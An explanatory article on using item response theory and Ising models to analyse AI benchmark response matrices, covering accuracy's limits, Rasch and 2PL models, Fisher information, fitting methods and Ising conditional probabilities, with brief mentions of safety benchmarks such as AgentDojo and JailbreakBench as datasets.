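# Item response theory and Ising models for measuring the capability and safety of AI systems

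## What does an accuracy score leave out?

Item response theory (IRT) and the Ising model are two families of statistical models for data that record which of many test-takers passed which of many questions. Psychologists and testing organisations developed IRT for examining people. The Ising model began in physics as an account of magnetism, and psychologists took it up about eighty years later. Both can also describe the results of AI benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to check what an AI system can do and whether it behaves safely.

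Benchmark results usually reach the public as accuracy, the share of questions that a system passed. Accuracy is easy to compute and explain, and it is good enough for many purposes. But it summarizes a much larger table of results, and averaging discards most of the information in that table.

### The response matrix

That table is the response matrix. It has one row per system and one column per item (a single question, prompt or task), and each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. On a safety benchmark the passing response is often a refusal, so a 1 may mean that the system declined to help with something dangerous.

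A system is whatever takes the test, and it can include more than a language model. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on evaluation data, each row for an agent benchmark represents a language model and its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors. The scaffold affects the result, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

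Here is an invented matrix with four systems and six items.

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

B and C have the same accuracy, but the only item they both pass is item 1, which everybody passes. The rows for D, B and A follow a pattern in which D passes items 1 and 2, B passes those and item 3, and A passes those and items 4 and 5. C's row doesn't fit this pattern, because C fails item 2, which even D passes, and passes item 6, which A fails. Items 5 and 6 may require a different skill that C has and the others lack, or C's training data may have contained those items. The answer key for item 6 could also be wrong, with C making the same mistake as the person who wrote it,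 or C may have got lucky. Six items are far too few to tell which explanation is right, and the accuracy scores in the last column don't show that C's results differ from the pattern at all.

Real matrices are larger and often have many more items than systems. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 134 systems by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 48 by 12,257 for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The safety matrices in the same collection tend to cover few systems. The matrix for the security part of AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack tool-using agents, has 28 systems by 949 items, and the one for JailbreakBench, which tests resistance to prompts designed to defeat a system's safeguards, has 18 by 100.

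A statistical model's cohort is the set of systems whose answers are used to fit it. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) points out that a cohort of AI systems consists of whichever systems researchers happened to evaluate, whereas a population of human test-takers has a known demographic structure.

### What averaging assumes

Write $x_{ij}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, and $M$ for the number of items. The accuracy of system $i$ is then

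$$\text{accuracy}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}.$$

An accuracy score gives every item the same weight, $1/M$, whether the item is trivial, hard, faulty or a near-copy of its neighbour. Equal weighting is a choice, and other weights can change the ranking. In the invented table, B and C tie only as long as items 2 and 3 together carry the same weight as items 5 and 6 together. Counting item 6 twice puts C ahead of B, with 4 points out of 7 against 3, while counting item 2 twice instead puts B ahead by the same margin.

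In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) argue that evaluators should take item difficulty into account, but not simply by giving hard items more points. Their reason is that a system that does well on hard items and badly on easy ones is unusual, and an evaluator would want to know about it. A weighted average can't reveal this pattern on its own, whatever the weights.

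An average score also depends on which items a system is given. Suppose an evaluator had given B only items 1 to 3 and A only items 4 to 6. B would score 100% and A 67%, although A passes everything that B passes and two more items. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI agent that scores 20% on one medical benchmark and 99% on another, leaving people unsure which result to trust. The same problem can arise within a single benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, had 1,055 problems, but the older systems had been tested on only the first 713 or 880. If the later problems are harder, a newer system can be better than an older one and still have a lower average.

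Faulty items can distort an accuracy score without being visible in it. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. One such error is a marking rule that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". In their illustration, revising the benchmark moves DeepSeek-R1 from ninth of eleven systems to second and raises its accuracy from 80.9% to 94.6%. They attribute this to removing the faulty items, but removal alone could raise the score to at most 88.7% (80.9/91.2), even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every discarded item. Either the revision also changed how other answers were marked or the figures are wrong. The basic complaint still holds, since nobody could have found those errors by looking at the averages, but the large change in ranking is weaker evidence for it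 than it appears.

### From scores to measurements

Truong and Koyejo distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they know how heat makes mercury expand. Accuracy on a reasoning benchmark is also a score. To treat it as a measurement of reasoning, we need to explain how reasoning produces passes and fails.

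A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, describe constructs as concepts that researchers do not observe directly but assume to underlie a range of behaviours. They argue that constructs matter because a general-purpose system will meet tasks that no benchmark contains, and a list of past task scores gives little basis for predicting how it will perform on them. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, roughly 22% of which did not define what they measured.

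A latent variable is the statistical counterpart of a construct, a quantity that analysts infer from the answers because they cannot observe it directly. A measurement model is a set of equations connecting the latent variable to the probability of each answer. Analysts can fit a latent variable to any response matrix, so a fitted variable does not necessarily correspond to the intended construct. Whether it does is a question of validity.

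Measurement models need a way to turn a position on an unbounded scale into a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1. The usual device is the log-odds. If a system has probability $p$ of passing an item, its odds of passing are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logistic function goes back the other way, from log-odds $z$ to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

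A system with an 80% chance of passing an item has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39. An even chance has log-odds of 0. Raising the system's log-odds by 1 multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.72, giving odds of 10.9 and a probability of 10.9/11.9, or 91.6%. Raising them by 1 again brings the probability to only 96.7%. Equal steps in log-odds change the probability less and less as it nears 0 or 1.

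Item response theory and Ising models both use this function. In item response theory, the log-odds of passing an item depend on the system's ability and the item's properties, while in an Ising model they depend on the item and on which other items the system passed.

A person might answer the same question differently tomorrow, so we can speak of that person's probability of getting it right. Truong and Koyejo observe that language models are often deterministic when temperature, the setting for randomness, is zero. A probability of 80% then can't refer to repeated attempts by one system. One interpretation is that 80% of equally able systems would answer the question correctly.

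### A shared cause or direct links

In most response matrices the columns correlate, meaning that systems that pass one item are more likely to pass certain others. Item response theory and Ising models offer competing explanations for this correlation.

In the standard example, from psychiatry, people who sleep badly also tend to lack energy and have low self-esteem. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) describes the traditional view that one latent variable, depression, causes all these symptoms and therefore the correlations among them. The network view doesn't need such a variable, because symptoms can affect one another. Poor sleep leads to loss of energy, which may lead to low self-esteem, which leads to brooding, which makes sleep worse. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) calls these views the common cause framework and the reciprocal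 affect framework, respectively. Item response theory belongs to the common cause framework, with ability as the cause. It assumes local independence, which means that once ability is known, the answer to one item gives no further help in predicting the answer to another. The Ising model belongs to the reciprocal affect framework and has only items and the links between them.

The two explanations imply different effects of treatment. Suppose a pill acts directly only on sleep. The other symptoms should stay roughly where they were if depression causes every symptom, but they should improve along with sleep if the symptoms cause one another.

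The network model needs careful interpretation when applied to AI. When an evaluator gives a system each benchmark item in a fresh session, one answer can't influence the next, so a link between two items must mean something else. The items might draw on the same source text or share a format that some systems handle badly. Truong and Koyejo suggest a more substantial interpretation, in which items test distinct skills that reinforce each other without a common cause. They work mainly with latent variables, but allow that some benchmark items may not fit them.

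A good fit to the data often can't establish which model is right, because Ising models and a class of IRT models with several abilities give exactly the same probabilities for the observed answers, as Epskamp and colleagues show.

### How the two families reached AI evaluation

Classical test theory, which treats a person's score as a true score plus random error, was the dominant approach to test scores in the first half of the twentieth century. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace the alternative, item response theory (IRT), to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 worked out how to place stimuli on a numerical scale using people's comparisons of pairs. In 1952 Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, set out a curve for each item that relates the chance of a correct answer to a latent variable. Allan Birnbaum developed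 versions of Lord's model in the late 1950s that used the logistic function, which is easier to work with. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960, in which items differ only in difficulty. Large testing programmes made little use of IRT before the 1980s, partly because the available methods and computers could not estimate the curves of many items at once. Nearly all of these programmes now rely on it.

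The other line starts in 1920, when the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed that the tiny magnets inside a solid can point only one way or the opposite way. He asked his doctoral student Ernst Ising to use this idea to explain permanent magnets. According to *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017), whose first author is Ising's son, the student solved the case of a single chain of magnets in 1924 and published the result the next year. The result was disappointing because the chain shows no magnetisation without an external field. On two- and three-dimensional grids, links between neighbours can align the magnets throughout the material, and this collective behaviour later attracted psychologists. In 2003 Peter Molenaar remarked on how closely the solution of the Ising model matched Rasch's. Network accounts of intelligence and of mental disorder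 followed from 2006, with symptoms or yes-or-no answers in place of magnets. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) names the Ising model as the first statistical model that researchers associated with this approach. A typical application, in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2026), uses 316 people's answers to 12 questions about verbal aggression.

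Machine-learning researchers began using IRT in the mid-2010s. In 2015 and 2016, Ricardo Prudêncio, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and their colleagues applied it to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. Also in 2016, John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu used it with human answers to build a scale for evaluating language processing, and a 2019 follow-up replaced the people with an artificial crowd of machine-learning systems. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo then used IRT to analyse how agents performed on Atari games and in a video-game competition.

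With language models, the matrices became much larger and evaluation became much more expensive. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that running one language model through the full HELM suite of benchmarks takes over 4,000 hours of processor time, or $10,000 in fees, and much of the work since 2024 has used IRT to reduce the number of items needed. Researchers applied IRT to safety benchmarks later. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight of them, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines one, HarmBench, in detail. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because, they say, the correct response there depends on context and values, though one of their own worked examples, AIR-Bench, is a safety benchmark.

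## How does item response theory turn answers into an ability estimate?

Item response theory models differ mainly in how many properties they give each item. *Item Response Theory – A Statistical Framework* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard models.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model gives item $j$ a single number, its difficulty $b_j$. If system $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, its chance of passing the item is

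$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

The log-odds of a pass are $\theta_i - b_j$, so ability and difficulty lie on the same scale. A system has a 50% chance of passing an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases, and changing $b_j$ shifts the curve left or right without changing its shape.

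All the curves have the same shape, so they never cross, and an item that is harder than another for one system is harder for every system. Comparisons between systems don't depend on the item either. If one system's ability is 1 higher than another's, its odds of passing any item are 2.72 times as high. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and Truong and Koyejo credit him with making it a requirement for measurement.

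The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any probability. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, and they usually set the cohort's average ability to 0. An ability of 0 then means average for that cohort, not a lack of ability.

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination $a_j$:

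$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Discrimination sets how steep the curve is. If two items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 0.5 and 2, a system with ability 1 has a 62% chance of passing the first and an 88% chance of passing the second. For a system with ability −1, the chances are 38% and 12%. The curves cross, so the steeper item is easier for the stronger system but harder for the weaker one. An item with a discrimination near 0 barely separates systems. A negative discrimination means that stronger systems fail the item more often, which may be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

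(Papers write this formula in several ways. Chen, Li and colleagues use $a_j\theta_i + d_j$ for the log-odds, which makes the difficulty $-d_j/a_j$. Others write $a_j\theta_i - b_j$ and still call $b_j$ the difficulty, although the ability that gives an even chance is then $b_j/a_j$. It's worth checking before comparing difficulties from two papers.)

On a multiple-choice item with four options, a system that knows nothing still passes about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL, allows for this with a guessing parameter $c_j$:

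$$P_{ij} = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

The curve now levels off at $c_j$ instead of 0. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty ($\theta_i = b_j$) no longer has an even chance of passing. If $c_j = 0.25$, it passes 62.5% of the time. A safety item can have a floor for reasons other than guessing. A very weak system might "pass" a test of harmful requests because it can't follow the request. In *Lost in Benchmarks*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) also give each item a ceiling below 1, which they call feasibility. An item with an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key might have a low ceiling, since even the best systems would often fail it.

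### Several abilities

A benchmark may call for more than one ability. Multidimensional IRT gives each system $K$ abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{j1}\theta_{i1}+\dots+a_{jK}\theta_{iK}+d_j)}}.$$

The intercept $d_j$ replaces the difficulty parameter and is higher for easier items. With two abilities, the curve becomes a surface that rises most steeply in the direction given by the item's discriminations. Because the model adds the terms for each ability, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The model therefore poorly describes items that require both abilities, such as an algebra problem in a language the system can't read. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a separate class of models for such items, in which a test-taker needs every skill listed for the item.

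The extra abilities are hard to interpret because different sets of abilities can fit the same answers equally well. Suppose that one item depends only on mathematical ability and another only on coding ability, each with a discrimination of 1, and that the two abilities are uncorrelated in the cohort. We could instead describe each system by a general ability (the sum of the two, divided by √2) and a leaning towards coding (coding minus mathematics, divided by √2). The mathematics item would then have discriminations of 0.71 and −0.71 on the new abilities, and the coding item 0.71 and 0.71, but every probability would stay the same. This change is a rotation of the axes, and *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) notes that no rotation changes the distribution of the answers when abilities follow a standard normal distribution. We therefore can't tell from the data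 alone whether the benchmark measures "mathematics and coding" or "general ability and a leaning towards coding".

Analysts address this by using information from outside the response matrix. They can declare in advance which items measure which ability and fix the other discriminations at zero, which rules out most rotations if the zeros are well placed. Or they can search for the rotation that leaves as many discriminations as possible close to zero, on the assumption that most items measure only one or two abilities. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead models a system's ability on a benchmark as a general ability plus an offset for that benchmark. Each choice can be sensible, but the labels given to the abilities depend partly on which assumptions the analyst makes.

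### The likelihood of a row

All of these models assume local independence, which lets analysts multiply probabilities. For a system with ability $\theta$ and a row of answers $x_1, \dots, x_M$, each 0 or 1, the probability of the whole row is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{M} P_j(\theta)^{x_j}\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_j}.$$

The likelihood of an ability $\theta$ is the product of one factor per item, $P_j$ for a pass and $1-P_j$ for a fail, where $P_j$ is the probability of passing item $j$ at that ability. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is the value of $\theta$ that makes this product largest.

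If something besides ability connects two items, such as a passage that both ask about, local independence fails, and multiplying the probabilities of their answers counts largely the same evidence twice.

### Why the number correct is enough under the Rasch model

Under the Rasch model, a row's likelihood has a very convenient form. Write $s = \sum_j x_j$ for the number of passes. A pass has probability $e^{\theta-b_j}/(1+e^{\theta-b_j})$ and a fail has probability $1/(1+e^{\theta-b_j})$, so

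$$L(\theta) = \prod_j \frac{e^{x_j(\theta-b_j)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_j}} = \frac{e^{\theta s}\; e^{-\sum_j x_j b_j}}{\prod_j \left(1+e^{\theta-b_j}\right)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every row of answers. In the numerator, ability $\theta$ appears only in the factor that contains $s$. The other factor depends on which items the system passed, but not on $\theta$.

Now take all the rows with exactly $s$ passes and ask how probable each one is, given that the system got $s$ right. Dividing the probability of the row by the total probability of all such rows cancels $e^{\theta s}$ and the denominator:

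$$P(x \mid s) = \frac{e^{-\sum_j x_j b_j}}{\sum_{y:\,\sum_j y_j = s} e^{-\sum_j y_j b_j}}.$$

The ability $\theta$ cancels out, so once we know the number $s$ of items a system passed, knowing which ones it passed adds no information about its ability. Statisticians call $s$ a sufficient statistic for $\theta$. Accuracy is $s/M$, where $M$ is the number of items, so it also loses no information about ability. For systems that took the same items, ranking by accuracy and ranking by estimated ability give the same order.

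Suppose three items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a system passes only one of them. By the formula above, the item it passes is the easiest one 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the hardest 9%. Passing only the hardest item is therefore much more surprising than passing only the easiest, but both results give the same ability estimate. Likewise, systems B and C in the invented table each passed three of six items, so the Rasch model would give them the same ability estimate despite C's strange pattern. That pattern is still evidence about whether the model fits C.

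The proof also depends on the Rasch model being true, which means that all questions have equal discrimination, guessing plays no role and the answers reflect a single ability. Truong and Koyejo conclude that evaluators should test whether the Rasch model fits before trusting an aggregate score.

### What replaces it under the 2PL

Repeating the calculation for the 2PL puts $a_j(\theta-b_j)$ in place of $\theta-b_j$, and the numerator becomes

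$$e^{\theta \sum_j a_j x_j}\; e^{-\sum_j a_j b_j x_j}.$$

If the discriminations are known, the answers affect the ability estimate only through $t = \sum_j a_j x_j$, the number of passes weighted by discrimination, so $t$ is a sufficient statistic for ability. Two systems with equal accuracy can have different estimated abilities because passing a more discriminating item adds more to $t$.

The Rasch model and the 2PL don't weight answers by difficulty. Federiakin (2025) writes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that latent variable models make correct answers to harder items count for more, but this isn't true of these two models when every system takes the same items. Difficulty matters in them only when systems have taken different items, because 50% on a hard set then implies more ability than 50% on an easy one.

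Under the 3PL, an item's weight depends on the system's ability. Differentiating the log-likelihood shows that item $j$ has weight $a_j$ times the share of passes at that ability that don't come from guessing. For a four-option item with a discrimination of 1, the weight is 0.97 for a system two units above the item's difficulty and 0.35 for one two units below. Harder items count for less than easier ones with the same discrimination, since a pass on a hard item is more likely to be a lucky guess.

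### Two systems that both score 50%

For example, a test might have four items, all with difficulty 0 and no guessing. Items 1 and 2 have a discrimination of 0.5, and items 3 and 4 have a discrimination of 2. One system passes only items 1 and 2, and another passes only items 3 and 4. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their weighted sums are 1 and 4.

To turn these sums into abilities, we also need a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities are plausible before seeing any answers. The usual choice is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes which abilities are plausible afterwards. The posterior peaks where

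$$t - \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta) = \theta.$$

The left side is the system's weighted sum minus the sum that the 2PL predicts for ability $\theta$. For the second system, the weighted sum is $t = 4$. At $\theta = 0.505$ the predicted sum is 3.495, so the difference is also 0.505 and the equation holds. By symmetry, the first system's estimate is −0.505, so the two estimates differ by about one unit even though the systems have the same accuracy.

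| | Passes | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Posterior peak | Posterior mean | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | Items 1 and 2 | 50% | 1 | −0.51 | −0.59 | −0.86 |
| Second system | Items 3 and 4 | 50% | 4 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The last column leaves out the prior, which pulls estimates towards 0. This effect is strong here because four items provide little evidence, and it weakens with more items. A prior is hard to avoid for a system that passes every item, because the likelihood keeps rising with $\theta$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

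This result is open to objection, since both systems passed two of four equally difficult items and the test's designers didn't decide that items 3 and 4 should count four times as much as the others. The weights came from the cohort's answers. An item gets a high discrimination when the systems that pass it also tend to pass the other items, so the weighting favours whatever most of the test has in common. Suppose that items 1 and 2 test resistance to two rare kinds of attack, while items 3 and 4 are near-copies of one familiar attack. Systems would tend to pass or fail the near-copies together, and the 2PL could assign both items a high discrimination for that reason alone. The system that resists the rare attacks would then get the lower safety estimate, even if the evaluator cared most about those attacks.

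The argument for the weights is that, if the 2PL is right, a pass on a steep item is much stronger evidence of high ability than a pass on a shallow one. A system with ability 1 is 7.4 times as likely to pass item 3 as a system with ability −1, but only 1.6 times as likely to pass item 1. Giving the two passes equal weight would lose some of the information from the steep item. This argument assumes that a single ability accounts for the answers, with no other links between the items, and that the discriminations are accurate. The ability must also be what the evaluator wants to measure, which is a question of validity that no formula can settle. If the aim is only to report what share of a fixed list of tasks a system can handle, unweighted accuracy is the right measure.

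Psychometricians disagree about what to do with items like these. According to Truong and Koyejo, followers of Rasch see unequal discriminations as a sign that the items don't measure the same thing, and would remove the ones that don't fit. Other users of IRT would keep them and use the 2PL to describe the differences. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler model when it fits well enough. Removing items restores equal weights but also changes what the test covers, so the objection partly applies to the Rasch approach too.

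### How precise is the estimate?

An ability estimate needs a standard error, and in IRT this comes from Fisher information. For a single item, Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the answer changes with ability, relative to the randomness in the answer. Under the 2PL it is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

The product $P(1-P)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the system has an even chance of passing, and it shrinks towards 0 as the outcome becomes predictable. An item therefore gives the most information about systems whose ability is close to its difficulty. Information is also proportional to the square of discrimination, so at their peaks an item with a discrimination of 2 gives 16 times as much information as one with 0.5 (1 against 0.0625). But for a system three units above the difficulty, the item with the higher discrimination gives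 less information than the other (0.010 against 0.037).

Under local independence, information adds up across items, and the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}.$$

For the four-item test, the total information is 2.125 at an ability of 0, which gives a standard error of 0.69. At an ability of 2, the information is only 0.24 and the standard error is 2.0, so the test is about three times as precise for an average system as for a strong one.

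A standard normal prior adds 1 to the information. Each of the two systems in the example then has a standard error of about 0.61, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.86. The estimated gap of 1.01 is not much larger than its standard error, so four items are only weak evidence for ranking the second system above the first.

Having more items reduces measurement error, and Federiakin argues that benchmarks have so many that error is generally not a concern. But the error also depends on how difficult the items are for the system being tested. With 1,000 items of discrimination 1, the standard error is 0.06 for a system with an even chance of passing each item and 0.32 for a system with a 99% chance. An almost solved benchmark therefore measures the strongest systems least precisely, and those are usually the systems people most want to compare. If the items are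 related, the true error is larger still, because the formula counts their information as if it were separate.

Evaluators can also use Fisher information to judge a benchmark before they rely on it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fits the 2PL to results from tasks on writing and checking logical proofs, then uses information to measure how well each task separates systems within a chosen band of ability. Adaptive testing applies the same idea to individual items, giving each system the items most informative about it.

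*Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* applies a similar calculation to the item parameters, using a matrix of Fisher information to describe how well changes in them can be detected from the answers. The information is exactly zero for changes that correspond to rotating the abilities, so testing more systems would not help detect those changes.

### Fitting the items

The calculations so far assume we know each item's difficulty and discrimination, but in practice analysts estimate them from the response matrix. Liao and colleagues separate calibration, which estimates the item parameters from a cohort, from scoring, which holds those parameters fixed and estimates a new system's ability.

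The obvious way to calibrate is joint maximum likelihood, which finds the abilities and item parameters that together maximise the product of the likelihoods of all the rows. It is fast, but each new system adds another ability to estimate. If the number of items stays the same, the errors in those abilities never average out, so the item estimates don't converge to the true values however many systems take the test. Truong and Koyejo regard the resulting bias as small for benchmarks with more than 100 items. In the Rasch model, analysts can avoid it entirely by working with $P(x \mid s)$, which contains the difficulties but no abilities.

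Marginal maximum likelihood is the most common method in modern testing, according to Chen, Li and colleagues, and it works for the 2PL and 3PL as well. It treats abilities as random draws from a population with density $f(\theta)$, usually a standard normal, and averages over them:

$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \int \prod_{j=1}^{M} P_j(\theta)^{x_{ij}}\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_{ij}} f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

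Only item parameters remain to be estimated. The integral has no neat solution, so software usually maximises $L$ with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Choose starting values for the item parameters, and replace the continuous range of abilities with a grid of points, each weighted according to $f$. Truong and Koyejo's example code uses 21 points.
2. For each system, calculate the likelihood of its row at every grid point, multiply by the weight of the point and rescale so that the results add up to 1. These numbers say how plausible each ability is for that system under the current item parameters.
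3. For each item, add these numbers up across all systems to get an expected count of systems at each grid point. Then add them up across only the systems that passed, to get an expected count of passes.
4. Choose new parameters for each item so that its curve fits those counts as well as possible. For the Rasch model, this means moving the difficulty until the predicted number of passes equals the actual number.
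5. Go back to step 2 with the new parameters, and stop when they no longer change noticeably.

A crude grid of abilities at −1, 0 and 1, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, illustrates the calculation for the second system in the four-item example. The likelihood of its row is 0.0055 at −1, 0.0625 at 0 and 0.1106 at 1. Multiplying these by the weights and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 2%, 52% and 46%. Step 3 therefore counts the system as 0.02 of a system at −1, 0.52 at 0 and 0.46 at 1, rather than assigning it a single ability.

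The likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak instead of the highest one. A separate scoring step then estimates the abilities, as *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) points out. The main drawback is that the grid grows quickly with the number of abilities, from 21 points for one ability to 441 for two and over four million for five. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*, consider the basic algorithm hardly feasible beyond about five abilities and describe faster versions that replace the grid with random draws.

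The product over $i$ treats the AI systems as independent draws from one population, which is questionable because many cohorts contain several versions of the same language model. Small cohorts cause further problems, since each item's curve is estimated only from the systems that took the test.

Bayesian fitting puts priors on the item parameters as well as on the abilities. Truong and Koyejo suggest a normal prior for difficulties and a log-normal prior for discriminations, which keeps them positive. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) then draws thousands of sets of parameter values from the posterior. The spread of the draws gives an interval for every parameter. The interval for an ability includes uncertainty about the items, which the simple standard error above ignores. Liao and colleagues chose MCMC because they found it easier than EM to adapt to new kinds of models, but it can be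 slow.

Variational fitting gives up some accuracy for speed. It approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate normal curve for each parameter. It then adjusts the curves' means and spreads to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximation and the true posterior, a measure of difference that is 0 when two distributions are identical. *py-irt* (2022) describes a Python library that takes this approach because marginal maximum likelihood scales poorly to large datasets. Treating the parameters as separate ignores correlations between their errors, so the uncertainty intervals are often too narrow.

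Zhou and colleagues compared several fitting methods on the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 items, using the model with both a floor and a ceiling for each item. Maximum likelihood, MCMC and two variational methods predicted 71–72% of held-out answers correctly. Their own method, which uses neural networks to produce the abilities and item parameters, reached 80%. The networks receive only an arbitrary label for each system and item, so they can't represent anything that a table of parameters couldn't. The improvement presumably comes from training that keeps the parameters away from extreme values, which matters a great deal when each item's four parameters are estimated from at most 12 answers.

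They also checked how consistently each method ranked the systems on two halves of the data. The neural method scored 1.00, and three of the other four scored 0.97. The 12 systems form 66 pairs, and a score of 0.97 means that only one pair changed order between the halves, so this comparison is very weak evidence about which method is best.

### Partial credit and continuous scores

Many AI evaluations have more than two possible scores. A grader might award 0 to 3 points for a solution, or distinguish a full refusal from a partial one. Turning such scores into 0s and 1s discards information, and the choice of cut-off can affect the results.

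Chen and Zhang describe two ways to extend the 2PL to ordered scores. The graded response model applies a 2PL curve to the chance of scoring at least $t$ points, with a separate difficulty for each value of $t$:

$$P(x_{ij} \ge t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_{jt})}}.$$

The generalised partial credit model instead uses neighbouring scores. Given that a score is either $t-1$ or $t$, the log-odds that it is $t$ are $a_j(\theta_i - b_{jt})$. The two models usually fit real data about equally well, and both reduce to the 2PL when the only scores are 0 and 1.

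For continuous scores between 0 and 1, such as automatic ratings of translations or summaries, Liao and colleagues convert the score itself to log-odds and assume that the result follows a normal distribution:

$$\ln\frac{x_{ij}}{1-x_{ij}} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(a_j\theta_i - b_j,\ \sigma_j^2\right).$$

Here $\sigma_j$ describes how noisy the scoring of item $j$ is, and the even point is $b_j/a_j$ because they use the other notation. They fitted this model to the translation and summarisation scores of 70 language models. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so analysts have to adjust such scores slightly before using the formula. This is a minor problem for translation ratings, which rarely reach either end, but a serious one for tasks where most systems either succeed completely or score 0.

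## How does an Ising model describe answers without a hidden ability?

An Ising model assigns a probability to every possible row of the response matrix, using only the items and the links between them. Each item $j$ has a threshold $\tau_j$, and each pair of items $j$ and $k$ has an edge $\omega_{jk}$. To find how probable a pattern of answers is, take the items that the system passed, add up their thresholds and the edges between them, and raise $e$ to that sum. The probability is proportional to the result:

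$$P(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_j \tau_j x_j+\sum_{j<k}\omega_{jk}\,x_jx_k\Bigr).$$

A failed item has $x_j=0$, so the terms for its threshold and edges are zero. The normalising constant $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all $2^M$ possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

(A high threshold makes an item easier to pass, which is the opposite of what the word suggests. Some papers keep the physicists' terms: Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman (2022), in *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics*, call thresholds external fields and edges couplings.)

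The 2PL gives each system its own ability, whereas the Ising model has no system-specific term and treats all the rows as independent draws from one distribution. If some systems pass nearly every item and others almost none, the model can represent that pattern only through its edges.

### One item at a time

Suppose we know a system's results on every item except item $j$. The pattern with a pass on $j$ and the pattern with a fail differ only in the terms that contain $x_j$. Everything else cancels when we divide one probability by the other, including $Z$:

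$$\frac{P(x_j=1,\ \text{others})}{P(x_j=0,\ \text{others})}=\exp\Bigl(\tau_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\omega_{jk}x_k\Bigr).$$

The left side is the odds of passing item $j$ given the other results, so

$$P(x_j=1\mid \text{others})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\tau_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\omega_{jk}x_k\right)}}.$$

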